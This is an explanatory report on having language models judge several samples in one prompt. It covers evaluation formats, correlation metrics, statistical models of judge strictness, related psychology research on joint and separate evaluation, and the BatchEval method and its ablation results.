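# Batch-wise evaluation by language models: judging several samples in one prompt

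## What judging several samples in one prompt means

In batch-wise evaluation, a large language model assesses several pieces of text in one prompt. Paying people to rate summaries, translations or chatbot answers is slow and expensive, and an alternative is to prompt a language model to do it. The model is then called a judge, and each output it assesses is a sample. Judges often receive one sample per prompt. When a prompt contains several, the judge can compare each sample with the others as it assesses them.

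Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts about which of two chatbot answers was better roughly as often as the experts agreed with one another. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduce the procedure to one line:

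E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to assess, C is the context around it (instructions, scale, examples), ⊕ joins the two into a prompt, P_LLM is the model generating text from that prompt, and E is the resulting evaluation, such as a score or a choice. When a prompt holds more than one sample, the only change is that each sample becomes part of the context for the others, which can make the evaluation better or worse.

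### Four formats on the same three answers

Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" and three answers to it:

- A: Air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so blue reaches the eye from all over the sky.
- B: It has to do with sunlight and the air.
- C: The sky reflects the sea.

A judge can handle them in four ways. The outputs below are invented.

| Format | Prompt, shortened | Output | Prompts needed |
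|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item judging | "Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy," then one answer | 8 for A; in separate prompts, 7 for B and 3 for C | 3 |
| Batch scoring | "Rate each of these three answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy. Return three numbers, in order," then A, B and C | 9, 5, 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | "Which answer is more accurate? Reply with its letter or 'tie'," then A and B | A | 3, one per pair |
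| Listwise ranking | "Order these three answers from most to least accurate," then A, B and C | A > B > C | 1 |

Prompts in actual use are longer but not very different. The single-answer prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. Their pairwise prompt lists much the same qualities and ends by asking for a choice between the first answer, the second and a tie. For batch scoring, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, gave the judge a search query and a numbered set of passages, and asked only for a list of labels from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer). A well-known listwise prompt, from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2023), numbers the passages and asks for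 the numbers in descending order of relevance, separated by "greater than" signs.

Surveys of the field do not always list all four. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judges, lists only pointwise (single-item), pairwise and listwise. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorts its test data into the same three categories. Batch scoring falls between pointwise and listwise, because its prompt looks like a listwise prompt but its output looks like a set of single-item scores.

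The judging format determines what the user can learn. A listwise verdict of A > B > C doesn't show whether A is good, since three wrong answers would still produce a winner. Korikov and colleagues point out that only the scoring formats can both rank the candidates and give each an absolute judgment. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematics, lists uses that need absolute judgments: marking against a rubric, giving feedback to learners, and reward modeling, where the scores are used to train another model. Relative verdicts have advantages too. Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer grading may miss subtle differences between two particular answers, and that absolute scores probably shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

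The formats also differ in how many prompts they need. Comparing every pair among n samples takes n(n − 1)/2 prompts, which is 45 for ten samples and 435 for thirty. That number doubles if each pair is judged in both orders to offset position bias (a change in verdict caused by where a sample appears in the prompt). A single batch-scoring prompt could cover all thirty samples.

### Two situations that share the word "batch"

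The three answers about the sky respond to the same input, so a reader could sensibly ask which is best. Korikov and colleagues used batches of this sort, since all the passages in a prompt were candidates for one query. Such passages can be compared directly. If the query is about the date of an event, and one passage gives the date while another only mentions the event, that difference is relevant to both labels.

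Other batches mix samples from different inputs. A judge might receive ten chatbot replies, each from a separate conversation, and score all ten for coherence. When the judge scores one reply, the other nine can give it a sense of the scale by showing what weak and strong coherence look like in this collection, though there is no need to rank a reply about football against one about tax. *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) builds its batches this way rather than from several models' answers to one question.

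A result from one situation may not hold in the other. Samples from different inputs can help the judge use the scale more consistently without helping it distinguish two close answers to the same question. Showing the judge rival answers to one question encourages it to distinguish them, but seeing three poor answers may mislead it about what a 10 looks like.

Two other uses of "batch" fall outside this report's subject. OpenAI's *Batch API* accepts large groups of separate requests, with a 24-hour turnaround and a 50% discount. Each request keeps its own prompt, so no sample can affect another, and a user can run single-item judging through the API. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also uses "batch prompting" for a prompt that assesses one sample on several criteria.

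### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers test a format by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference verdicts, usually from people. Suppose human raters give the three answers about the sky 9, 5 and 1, while the judge gives them 8, 7 and 3 in single-item judging.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

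where x and y are the two scores for a sample and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it comes to 0.94. The measure ignores level: if the judge took two points off every score, r would not move. For this reason *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, cautions that agreement or correlation does not calibrate a numeric score. A judge with a high r can still be a bad guide to whether a 7 is good enough to publish.

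Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a sample's two ranks and n is the number of samples. The judge ranked the three answers in the human order, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1. If the judge had given A a 7 and B an 8, A and B would have swapped ranks, and Spearman would have dropped to 0.5 but Pearson only to 0.76.

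Accuracy against human preference is a suitable measure for pairwise verdicts. If people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and the judge agrees only on the first two pairs, its accuracy is two thirds. Accuracy also depends on whether ties are included. In the expert comparison by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on opening questions matched the human vote 66% of the time with ties and 85% without. Two human experts agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. Random choice would score 33% with ties and 50% without, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether ties were included.

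Search tasks use two other measures. One is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which applies when every sample is either relevant or not. Precision is the share of accepted samples that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant samples that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge scores four passages 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only the passages scored 3 and 1 are relevant. If the threshold accepts only the top passage, precision is 1 and recall is ½. Lowering the threshold to accept the top three raises recall to 1 but reduces precision to ⅔, because one of the three is irrelevant. The area, calculated in steps at each relevant passage, is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83. Korikov and colleagues chose AUC-PR because relevant passages are rare in search data.

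NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) measures the quality of a ranking, giving most weight to the top. In a common version, each sample contributes its relevance divided by log₂(position + 1), and NDCG is the total divided by the total for a perfect ordering. If three passages have relevance 3, 2 and 0 and a judge swaps the first two, the total is 2 + 3/1.585 = 3.89. The best possible total is 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.91. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten places.

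### High correlation, poor choices

None of these measures specifies which samples to compare, and that choice can decide the result. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the options used in machine translation, where N systems each translate M source texts. A researcher can compute one correlation over all N × M scores, or compute a correlation over the scores of the N translations of each source text and average the results. These two methods can give very different numbers.

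For example, people rate two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. A judge scores the same answers, in the same order, 8 and 9, then 2 and 3. The judge gives the worse answer to each question the higher score, yet the Pearson correlation over all four scores is 0.95, because the judge and the people both score the answers to the easy question much higher.

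This happens with real metrics. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined 26 automatic metrics for English-to-German translation, including one that uses only the source text and so gives every translation of it the same score. Across the whole dataset, that metric's correlation with human scores was 0.262, which ranked thirteenth. BLEU, a long-established metric based on word overlap, scored 0.149. Among translations of the same source, the source-only metric's correlation was zero. A metric can therefore reach the middle of the ranking by predicting which texts are hard to translate. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found a milder form of the problem in ordinary metrics. Their correlation with human scores generally dropped when the comparison was limited to translations of the same source, though BLEU's rose.

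Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gap for language models as judges. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100. Landesberg then split every score into two parts:

S(x,i) = μ(x) + ε(x,i)

The term μ(x) is the average for prompt x, and ε(x,i) is how far answer i is above or below that average. Only ε matters to someone choosing among the four answers. But differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and achieved 21% of the gain in quality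 over random choice that perfect selection would have produced.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 66.5% of comparisons. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties them all, the user picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, however well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones.

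Better judges have a smaller gap between overall and within-prompt correlation, but the gap remains. On a 500-prompt sample, Landesberg found that GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and all five judges in that test did worse within prompts than across them. The overall correlation also depends on the mix of answers. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the pool for the main GPT-5 test raised it from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

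Overall correlation can still be the right measure for ranking whole systems by their average over many prompts, but it is the wrong one for picking an answer. When a study mixes samples from different inputs and reports a higher correlation over all of them, the increase may come from the judge using the scale more consistently. It doesn't establish whether the judge would choose better between competing answers to the same input.

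### Information or interference

Seeing other samples may give a judge useful information or interfere with its verdict. Yuan and colleagues argue that it adds information, because human raters use both a criterion's definition and comparisons between samples, while a judge with one sample per prompt has only the definition. Schulhoff and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that putting several samples in one prompt often degrades performance. Both effects may well occur in the same prompt. Korikov and colleagues note that scoring passages one at a time rules out bias from their order but also withholds any useful context in the other passages.

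In the table's invented example, the judge gave answer B a 7 when scoring it alone and a 5 when scoring it with A and C. The human raters gave it a 5, so judging it with the other answers helped. If the raters had given it a 7, the same two-point drop would have been interference. The judge's output alone would not show which had happened.

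## Reasons to expect comparison to help, from theory and from human raters

A judge may be stricter in one prompt than in the next. If it scores two samples in separate prompts, that change in strictness contributes to the difference between their scores. Putting both samples in one prompt avoids this because the same strictness applies to both. A simple statistical model shows how large this advantage could be and how easily it could disappear.

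### A shared shift in strictness

Suppose every score is a sum:

score = true quality + shift + noise

The shift is how lenient or strict the judge is during one call, meaning one prompt and its reply. It is the same for all samples in a call and new for each call, while the noise is different for every sample. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4 points, and the shift and the noise both follow normal distributions centered on zero, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5. When the model scores A and B in separate calls, the difference between their scores contains two shifts and two noise terms. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.5²) = 1.10. The chance that A gets the higher score is Φ(0.4/1.10), or 64%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below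 z.

In a shared call, subtracting one score from the other removes the shift. If nothing else changed, the judge would order the pair correctly 71% of the time. But the judge has more text to read and may assess each answer less carefully, which would raise the noise.

| Arrangement | Noise | Standard deviation of the difference | Pair in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 0.5 | 1.10 | 64% |
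| One shared call, mild crowding | 0.6 | 0.85 | 68% |
| One shared call, heavy crowding | 0.9 | 1.27 | 62% |
| Different batches, mild crowding | 0.6 | 1.20 | 63% |

The shared call is better when its noise level is below √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78. In general, sharing a call helps as long as crowding adds less variance than the shift did.

The last row applies when there are more samples than fit in one prompt. Two samples in different batches have different shifts, just as in separate calls, and crowding makes them even harder to compare. If a user divides 100 samples into batches of ten, each sample shares its prompt with only nine of the other 99. Accuracy over all pairs would be about 63.5%, slightly worse than with separate calls. Putting all the rival answers to a question in the same batch avoids this problem, because only those answers need to be compared with each other.

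Repeated judging helps in every arrangement. If the judge scores both samples five times, with fresh shifts and noise each time, and the user averages the scores, separate calls order the pair correctly 79% of the time. The shared call reaches 85% with mild crowding and 76% with heavy crowding.

### Why averaging works, and when new companions help

The gain from averaging follows from an exact identity. Let s₁ to s_N be the scores that a judge gives one sample on N occasions, s̄ their mean, and y the human score. Each error splits into two parts:

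sᵢ − y = (sᵢ − s̄) + (s̄ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term, 2(sᵢ − s̄)(s̄ − y). Averaged over all N scores, the cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

(s̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σ(sᵢ − y)² − (1/N) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus the variance of the scores. For example, if a sample that a human rated 3 receives scores of 2, 4 and 4, each score is off by one point, so the average squared error is 1. The mean is 3.33 and the variance is 0.89, so the squared error of the mean is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, which matches (3.33 − 3)².

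Yuan and colleagues use this identity to argue for changing the batches between rounds of scoring, since new companions should make a sample's scores vary more. The extra variance may not help, though, because the two terms on the right are not independent, and whatever increases the variance can increase the average error by as much or more.

Suppose a judge sees the same batch three times and scores one sample 4, 4 and 4, where the human score is 3. The average squared error is 1 and the variance is zero, so averaging the scores does not reduce the error. If changing the other samples in the batch makes the scores 2, 4 and 4, each score is still off by 1, but the errors partly cancel when averaged. Now suppose the judge originally gave the correct score each time, and changing the other samples makes the scores 1, 3 and 4. The variance rises from zero to 1.56, the average squared error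 rises from zero to 1.67, and the mean is no longer correct.

Changing the other samples in the prompt between rounds makes the mean score more accurate if it replaces a constant error with one that varies, but not if it only adds a varying error. Let b be the error that is the same in every round, v the standard deviation of the error that changes independently between rounds, and N the number of rounds. The expected squared error of the mean is b² + v²/N. If b is 1 and v is zero, this is 1 for any number of rounds. If reshuffling reduces b to 0.6 and raises v to 0.8, a single score is no better on average, but the mean of five has an expected squared error of 0.49. If v rises to 0.8 and b stays at 1, the mean of five has an expected squared error of 1.13.

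Reshuffling samples into different batches can remove errors caused by which samples were judged together, but not errors the judge makes in every batch, such as favoring long answers.

### Thurstone's law

Psychologists studied the shared shift long before language models existed. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to turn many "this one is better" verdicts into distances on a scale. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same handwriting specimen looks a little better on one occasion than on another, so each specimen has an average position on the scale and a spread around it. The law is:

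S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their spreads. The term x₁₂ converts a win rate into standard deviations. If the first specimen wins half the time, x₁₂ is zero, and if it wins 75% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.67. The correlation r measures whether the observer's momentary errors about the two specimens go in the same direction.

Thurstone gave two reasons why r might not be zero. The first is the shared shift. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. In the example with mild crowding, r is 0.5. The second reason is contrast, which makes r negative. When one specimen strikes the observer as unusually fine, the other looks worse beside it. An observer who overrates A by accident then also underrates B, so the pair is harder to order. If r were −0.5 instead of 0.5 in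 the same example, accuracy would fall from 68% to 61%.

Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complex material such as handwriting or children's drawings, and proposed setting r to zero. This was a reasoned guess, and the paper contains no measurements to support it. The value of r affects the results. With equal spreads of 1, a 75% win rate means a distance of 0.95 if r is zero but 0.67 if r is 0.5.

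A Thurstone scale has an arbitrary zero point, so like a judge's pairwise verdicts, it doesn't show whether any specimen is good. Collecting the comparisons also takes a lot of work. Thurstone's later paper *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* describes a shortcut, which is to have each observer rank the whole set. A ranking implies a verdict on every pair, so one ranking of five specimens supplies ten comparisons.

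### What people notice when they see options together

In Thurstone's account, judging two things together can reduce error. It can also provide information that is missing when each is judged alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary tended to offer more.

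Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate in isolation. Most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries made the number of entries easier to judge.

Hsee tested this explanation in three further experiments. In one, 112 students set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written ten programs in an unfamiliar language called KY, while the other had a 3.0 average and had written 70. Students rated how well they could tell what the figures meant on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. When they saw both candidates, they gave the higher salary to the one with more programs, but when they saw each alone, they gave a much higher salary to the one with better grades.

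The most useful experiment for present purposes concerned CD players, because Hsee could switch the reversal off. The 202 participants learned each player's capacity and its level of sound distortion, and that less distortion was better. Some also learned that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average amounts for both studies:

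| Option | Seen with the other option | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player, 0.003% distortion, holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player, 0.01% distortion, holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| Same 5-disc player, with the range of distortion given | $222 | $222 |
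| Same 20-disc player, with the range of distortion given | $186 | $177 |

People who saw only one player, but were told the range in one sentence, preferred the same player as people who saw both.

Another experiment in the 1999 review shows how much such background information matters. The researchers asked 294 students to each rate one applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew nothing else about the exam, some knew the average score was 1,250, and some knew scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

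| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students with no background information gave the worst and best possible applicants nearly the same rating. Students who knew the average separated good scores from bad ones but made little distinction within each group. Only students who knew the range distinguished all four. A language-model judge that gives most samples a 7 may have the same problem as the students with no background information. Other samples in the prompt would give it information about the range, but so might a rubric that describes a very bad answer and a very good one.

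These effects seem to depend on what people see, not on the kind of answer they give. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments in which people either chose between gambles or put a price on each. People preferred the riskier gambles by both methods when they saw the gambles separately, but the preference reversed when they saw them together. If the same holds for language models, batch scoring could capture the benefit of comparison without asking for a ranking.

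### Whether the joint verdict is the better one

A reversal shows that two ways of judging disagree, but not which is right. A torn dictionary, for example, has no correct price to check the two judgments against. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments in this literature as a whole do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

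In some cases, though, comparison clearly improves judgment. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as useful, since its owner can throw the broken pieces away, and people who saw both sets side by side preferred it.

Comparison can also lead to mistakes. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) give the example of an interviewer choosing between two research engineers, one who speaks more fluently and one who has stronger technical skills. Comparing them directly may draw the interviewer's attention to fluency, because it is the easiest difference to see. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people facing complex choices relied on a small part of the available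 information. They suspect that language models behave similarly.

Both accounts can be right. A comparison makes differences easier to notice, which is useful if the differences are relevant to the criterion. The dictionary buyers had overlooked the number of entries, which a music student should care about. The interviewer already noticed fluency without a comparison and gives it even more weight with one. A comparison is most likely to mislead a judge model when two answers differ in an obvious but unimportant way, such as length or tone, and also in an important way that takes work to check.

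### Contrast

Comparison may help people order the options in front of them and still distort the scores they give. Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, summarizes decades of experiments in one equation:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment of an item on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item in the set to 1 for the highest. F is the item's rank, expressed as the share of other items in the set below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. In this account, called range-frequency theory, a rating depends entirely on the other items in the set.

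If the same model applied to text, with w at 0.5, a summary's rating would depend on the rest of its batch. Consider a summary with a true quality of 6 in a weak batch, where the others have qualities of 2, 3, 4 and 10. It is halfway along the range, so R is 0.5, and three of the four others are below it, so F is 0.75. J is then 0.625, or 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. In a strong batch, where the others have qualities of 2, 8, 9 and 10, R is still 0.5, but F drops to 0.25 and the rating to 4.4. The summary with a true quality of 8 in that strong batch gets a 6.6, the same rating the worse summary received in the weak batch.

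The order within each batch remains correct, because a better item always has a higher R and a higher F, but scores from different batches are no longer comparable. This kind of contrast would not harm a user who wants the best of five rival answers, but a user who wants every answer above 6 would accept and reject the wrong ones.

Parducci's data suggest that the effects are large. In one experiment, participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, usually near the top of that range. Another won between 7 and 27 cents, usually near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per card, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w at 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5. In another experiment, participants rated the size of a medium square about a quarter of the scale higher when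 most of the squares were small than when most were large. This effect is much stronger than Thurstone expected for handwriting, though he might have predicted a stronger effect for squares because they are simpler.

People show less contrast when they think the items are of different kinds. In *Compared to what?*, Zellner, Rohm and colleagues had people rate drinks and birds after tasting or seeing very good examples. The good examples lowered the ratings, but by far less when the researchers said those examples belonged to another category. This effect might favor batches of samples from different inputs, if a judge treats answers to different questions as different kinds of items.

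One outstanding answer in a batch may also make average answers harder to tell apart. In *Categorization reduces the effect of context on hedonic preference* (2009), people who had just encountered something they liked better showed weaker preferences between moderately pleasant items. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because an extreme item stretches the range and leaves the others closer together.

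The guarantee that order survives within a batch is also limited to qualities where more is better. In *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, Wedell and Pettibone (1999) showed people schematic faces with different eye gaps and nose widths, where the most pleasant face is somewhere in the middle. When the range of faces changed, people's ideal moved toward the average of the new set, and some preferences reversed. Length and formality in writing may behave the same way. A batch of very long answers might change what length a judge considers suitable, and so change how it orders two particular answers.

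### People rating machine-written text side by side

The closest research is about people rating the output of language software. In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) tested three rating methods on systems that turn structured data into sentences. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems and had three crowd workers rate each output.

The first method was an ordinary six-point scale. In the second, magnitude estimation, workers compared each output with a reference sentence that already had a number. They doubled the number for an output that seemed twice as good and halved it for one half as good. RankME kept the open-ended numbers but also had workers rank the systems' outputs against one another. The researchers measured agreement between workers with the intra-class correlation, for which 1 means perfect agreement and values around zero mean none. When workers rated each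 criterion in a separate task, the results were:

| Criterion | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME had the highest agreement on every criterion, but it differs from the six-point scale in two ways, since it uses magnitude estimation and adds ranking. The column for magnitude estimation helps separate the two effects. For overall quality, changing the scale raised agreement by 0.19 and adding the ranking raised it by another 0.08. For naturalness, each change added 0.15.

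Comparison seems to have helped most when workers rated one criterion at a time. When they rated all three at once, agreement on overall quality was 0.10 with RankME and 0.22 with magnitude estimation. For informativeness, the plain six-point scale had the highest agreement of the three methods, at 0.93 against 0.72 for RankME.

Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence than accuracy. When several workers see the same outputs together, contrast may push their ratings in the same direction, making them agree more without being more correct. Even so, RankME was the only method that clearly separated all three systems on overall quality. A related project, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), soon used the method more widely, showing crowd workers five outputs at a time from a pool of 20 competing systems and a baseline.

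### Why the translation campaigns stopped ranking

Machine translation researchers, by contrast, moved away from comparison. The annual WMT conference runs a competition between translation systems, with human raters as the final authority. Until 2016 its official method was relative ranking. A rater saw a source sentence, a human translation and up to five machine translations, and ranked the machine translations from best to worst. The organizers then split each ranking into pairs, as Thurstone had proposed.

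Raters' rankings were not especially consistent. The organizers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 2016 the average between raters was 0.36. When raters saw the same pair twice, their agreement with themselves was only 0.53. Converting the comparisons into an overall ranking of systems was also difficult. In 2014 Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme noted that the organizers had changed the formula several times in a few years, and proposed a version of TrueSkill, which WMT adopted. TrueSkill, an algorithm Microsoft developed to rate Xbox players, updates an estimate of each system's ability after every comparison.

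In 2016 the organizers tried out direct assessment alongside ranking. In this method a rater sees one machine translation and a human reference, and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well the machine translation expresses the same meaning. It became the official method the next year. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, presented the reasons at that year's conference:

- The two methods ranked the systems almost identically. The correlation between them was between 0.92 and 0.997 across seven language pairs.
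- Direct assessment was faster. Ranking needed about eight hours of work per system, while 500 direct assessments took about two and a half.
- Raters did not need to know the source language, so crowd workers could handle all translations into English. Ranking had relied on the researchers themselves.

Direct assessment also found nearly as many significant differences between systems as ranking did. Graham called this comparison unfair, though, because the organizers had merged identical translations only in the ranking data.

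These reasons do not include comparison making raters less accurate. The high correlations are also for whole systems, with scores averaged over many translations. Averaging removes most of the noise and the effect of raters' strictness, which comparison is meant to reduce, so the correlations do not show that direct assessment is as good as comparison at choosing between two translations of one sentence.

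In direct assessment, the organizers correct for differences in strictness by standardizing each rater's scores, subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This puts harsh and lenient raters on the same scale without showing them translations together. It works because each person rates many translations. It corrects lasting differences between raters, but it can't correct for changes in a rater's mood from one translation to the next.

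### Applying the human results to language models

People who rate items one at a time can still compare each item with the ones they rated earlier. Graham's figures imply that a direct-assessment rater scored about 100 translations in a half-hour session. After the first dozen, such a rater knows what good and bad translations look like in this collection. Hsee and colleagues likewise note that someone who sees options one after another can remember the earlier ones, so separate and joint evaluation are two ends of a continuum. A language model judging single items starts every call with no memory of the previous sample, so it is closer to Hsee's students, who saw only one dictionary, than to WMT's raters. The success of direct assessment with people is therefore weak evidence for single-item judging by models.

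The argument from mood may transfer poorly to judge models. People get tired and irritable, but a judge model receives the same instructions in every call. If its strictness never changes, it affects all samples equally and cancels out even when they are scored in separate calls. In the opening example, setting the shift in strictness to zero raises the accuracy of separate calls from 64% to 71%. The shared call with mild crowding stays at 68%, so comparison now lowers accuracy. A user can check whether a judge's standard shifts by having it score the same batch repeatedly and seeing whether all the scores rise and fall together.

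Hsee's argument about missing information doesn't depend on mood, so it is more likely to apply to language models. But a model trained on millions of essays may be able to recognize a weak one without seeing others. Comparison should help more when the criterion is unusual or the type of text is unfamiliar, and less when the prompt already describes the ends of the scale.

Parducci's work suggests that a judge should score an average sample lower among strong companions than among weak ones, while keeping the order within each batch mostly correct. It doesn't show whether a language model will behave this way, or by how much. Studies of people also can't estimate the crowding term, which makes the difference between 68% and 62% in the example, because a person ranking five short translations can reread each one as often as necessary. Only tests on language models can measure how much a model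 loses when it has to score ten long answers at once.

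## The BatchEval experiments

Schulhoff and colleagues report that by 2023 some researchers were already giving judges several samples per prompt, mainly to save money. Yuan and colleagues, from the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, thought this could also make the scores more accurate. They released a method called BatchEval as a preprint around the start of 2024 and presented it that August at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. In the abstract, they report correlations with human ratings 10.5% higher than those of the best existing methods, at 64% of the cost.

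Most of the experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. The paper's more lasting results come from tests that change one design choice at a time. These suggest that some ways of building a batch are worse than not batching at all.

### The algorithm

BatchEval scores a whole dataset on one criterion, such as coherence, in five rounds:

1. Divide the samples at random into batches of ten.
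2. Put each batch in one prompt, along with the task, the criterion and the scale. The judge writes a short analysis of all ten samples, then gives all ten scores.
3. Use the scores to form new batches, each containing a mixture of good and bad samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every sample has five scores, and average them.

For 100 samples this takes 50 calls. The prompts ask for decimal scores, describe what a score near each whole number means, and tell the judge to "carefully horizontally compare the given samples".

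To form the mixed batches, the program sorts the samples by score and cuts the list into ten groups. The first batch takes the first sample from each group, the second batch takes the second sample, and so on. With 100 samples, the first batch contains those ranked 1st, 11th, 21st and so on to 91st. A sample that drops from 23rd to 24th moves from the third batch to the fourth, so after small changes in the scores, many samples are judged alongside different ones.

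Each round gives a sample new companions so that its errors vary between rounds, because averaging can't remove an error that stays the same. A chart in the paper shows that BatchEval's individual scores had smaller errors on average than those from single-item judging, and also varied more. Both differences reduce the error of the mean.

Yuan and colleagues print in full one GPT-4 reply that scores ten conversations for coherence. Four of the ten analyses are identical word for word, and those four conversations all get a 3. The other six get one 2.8, three 2.5s and two 1.5s. The prompt told GPT-4 to compare the conversations, but none of the analyses mentions another conversation. GPT-4 may have compared them without writing the comparisons down.

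### Which design choices mattered

The team tested variants on Topical-Chat, a dataset in which each sample is a conversation and a possible next reply. People had rated the replies for qualities such as naturalness and coherence.

The main single-item baseline, which Yuan and colleagues call CloserLook, asks the judge to analyze a sample and then rate it. The prompt comes from Chiang and Lee's *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), which found that asking ChatGPT for an analysis or explanation gave correlations comparable to, and often higher than, asking only for a number. Yuan and colleagues also tested CloserLook with scored samples as examples, and they tested G-Eval, a 2023 method in which the judge first writes its own evaluation steps.

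The table gives average correlations with human ratings over five criteria, all with GPT-4. Each BatchEval variant differs from the default in one respect.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEval, default | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| Whole-number scores | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| Rank the samples, then score them | 0.734 | 0.744 |
| New random batches each round | 0.731 | 0.737 |
| Analyze and score one sample at a time | 0.728 | 0.739 |
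| CloserLook with worked examples | 0.700 | 0.727 |
| CloserLook | 0.682 | 0.702 |
| Batches of similar quality | 0.671 | 0.656 |
| G-Eval | 0.633 | 0.641 |

One variant still puts all ten samples in one prompt, but the judge analyzes and scores each sample before moving on to the next. In the default, the judge analyzes all ten before scoring any, which raised the average correlation by 0.024. The largest gain was in judging whether the reply was understandable, where the correlation rose from 0.642 to 0.694.

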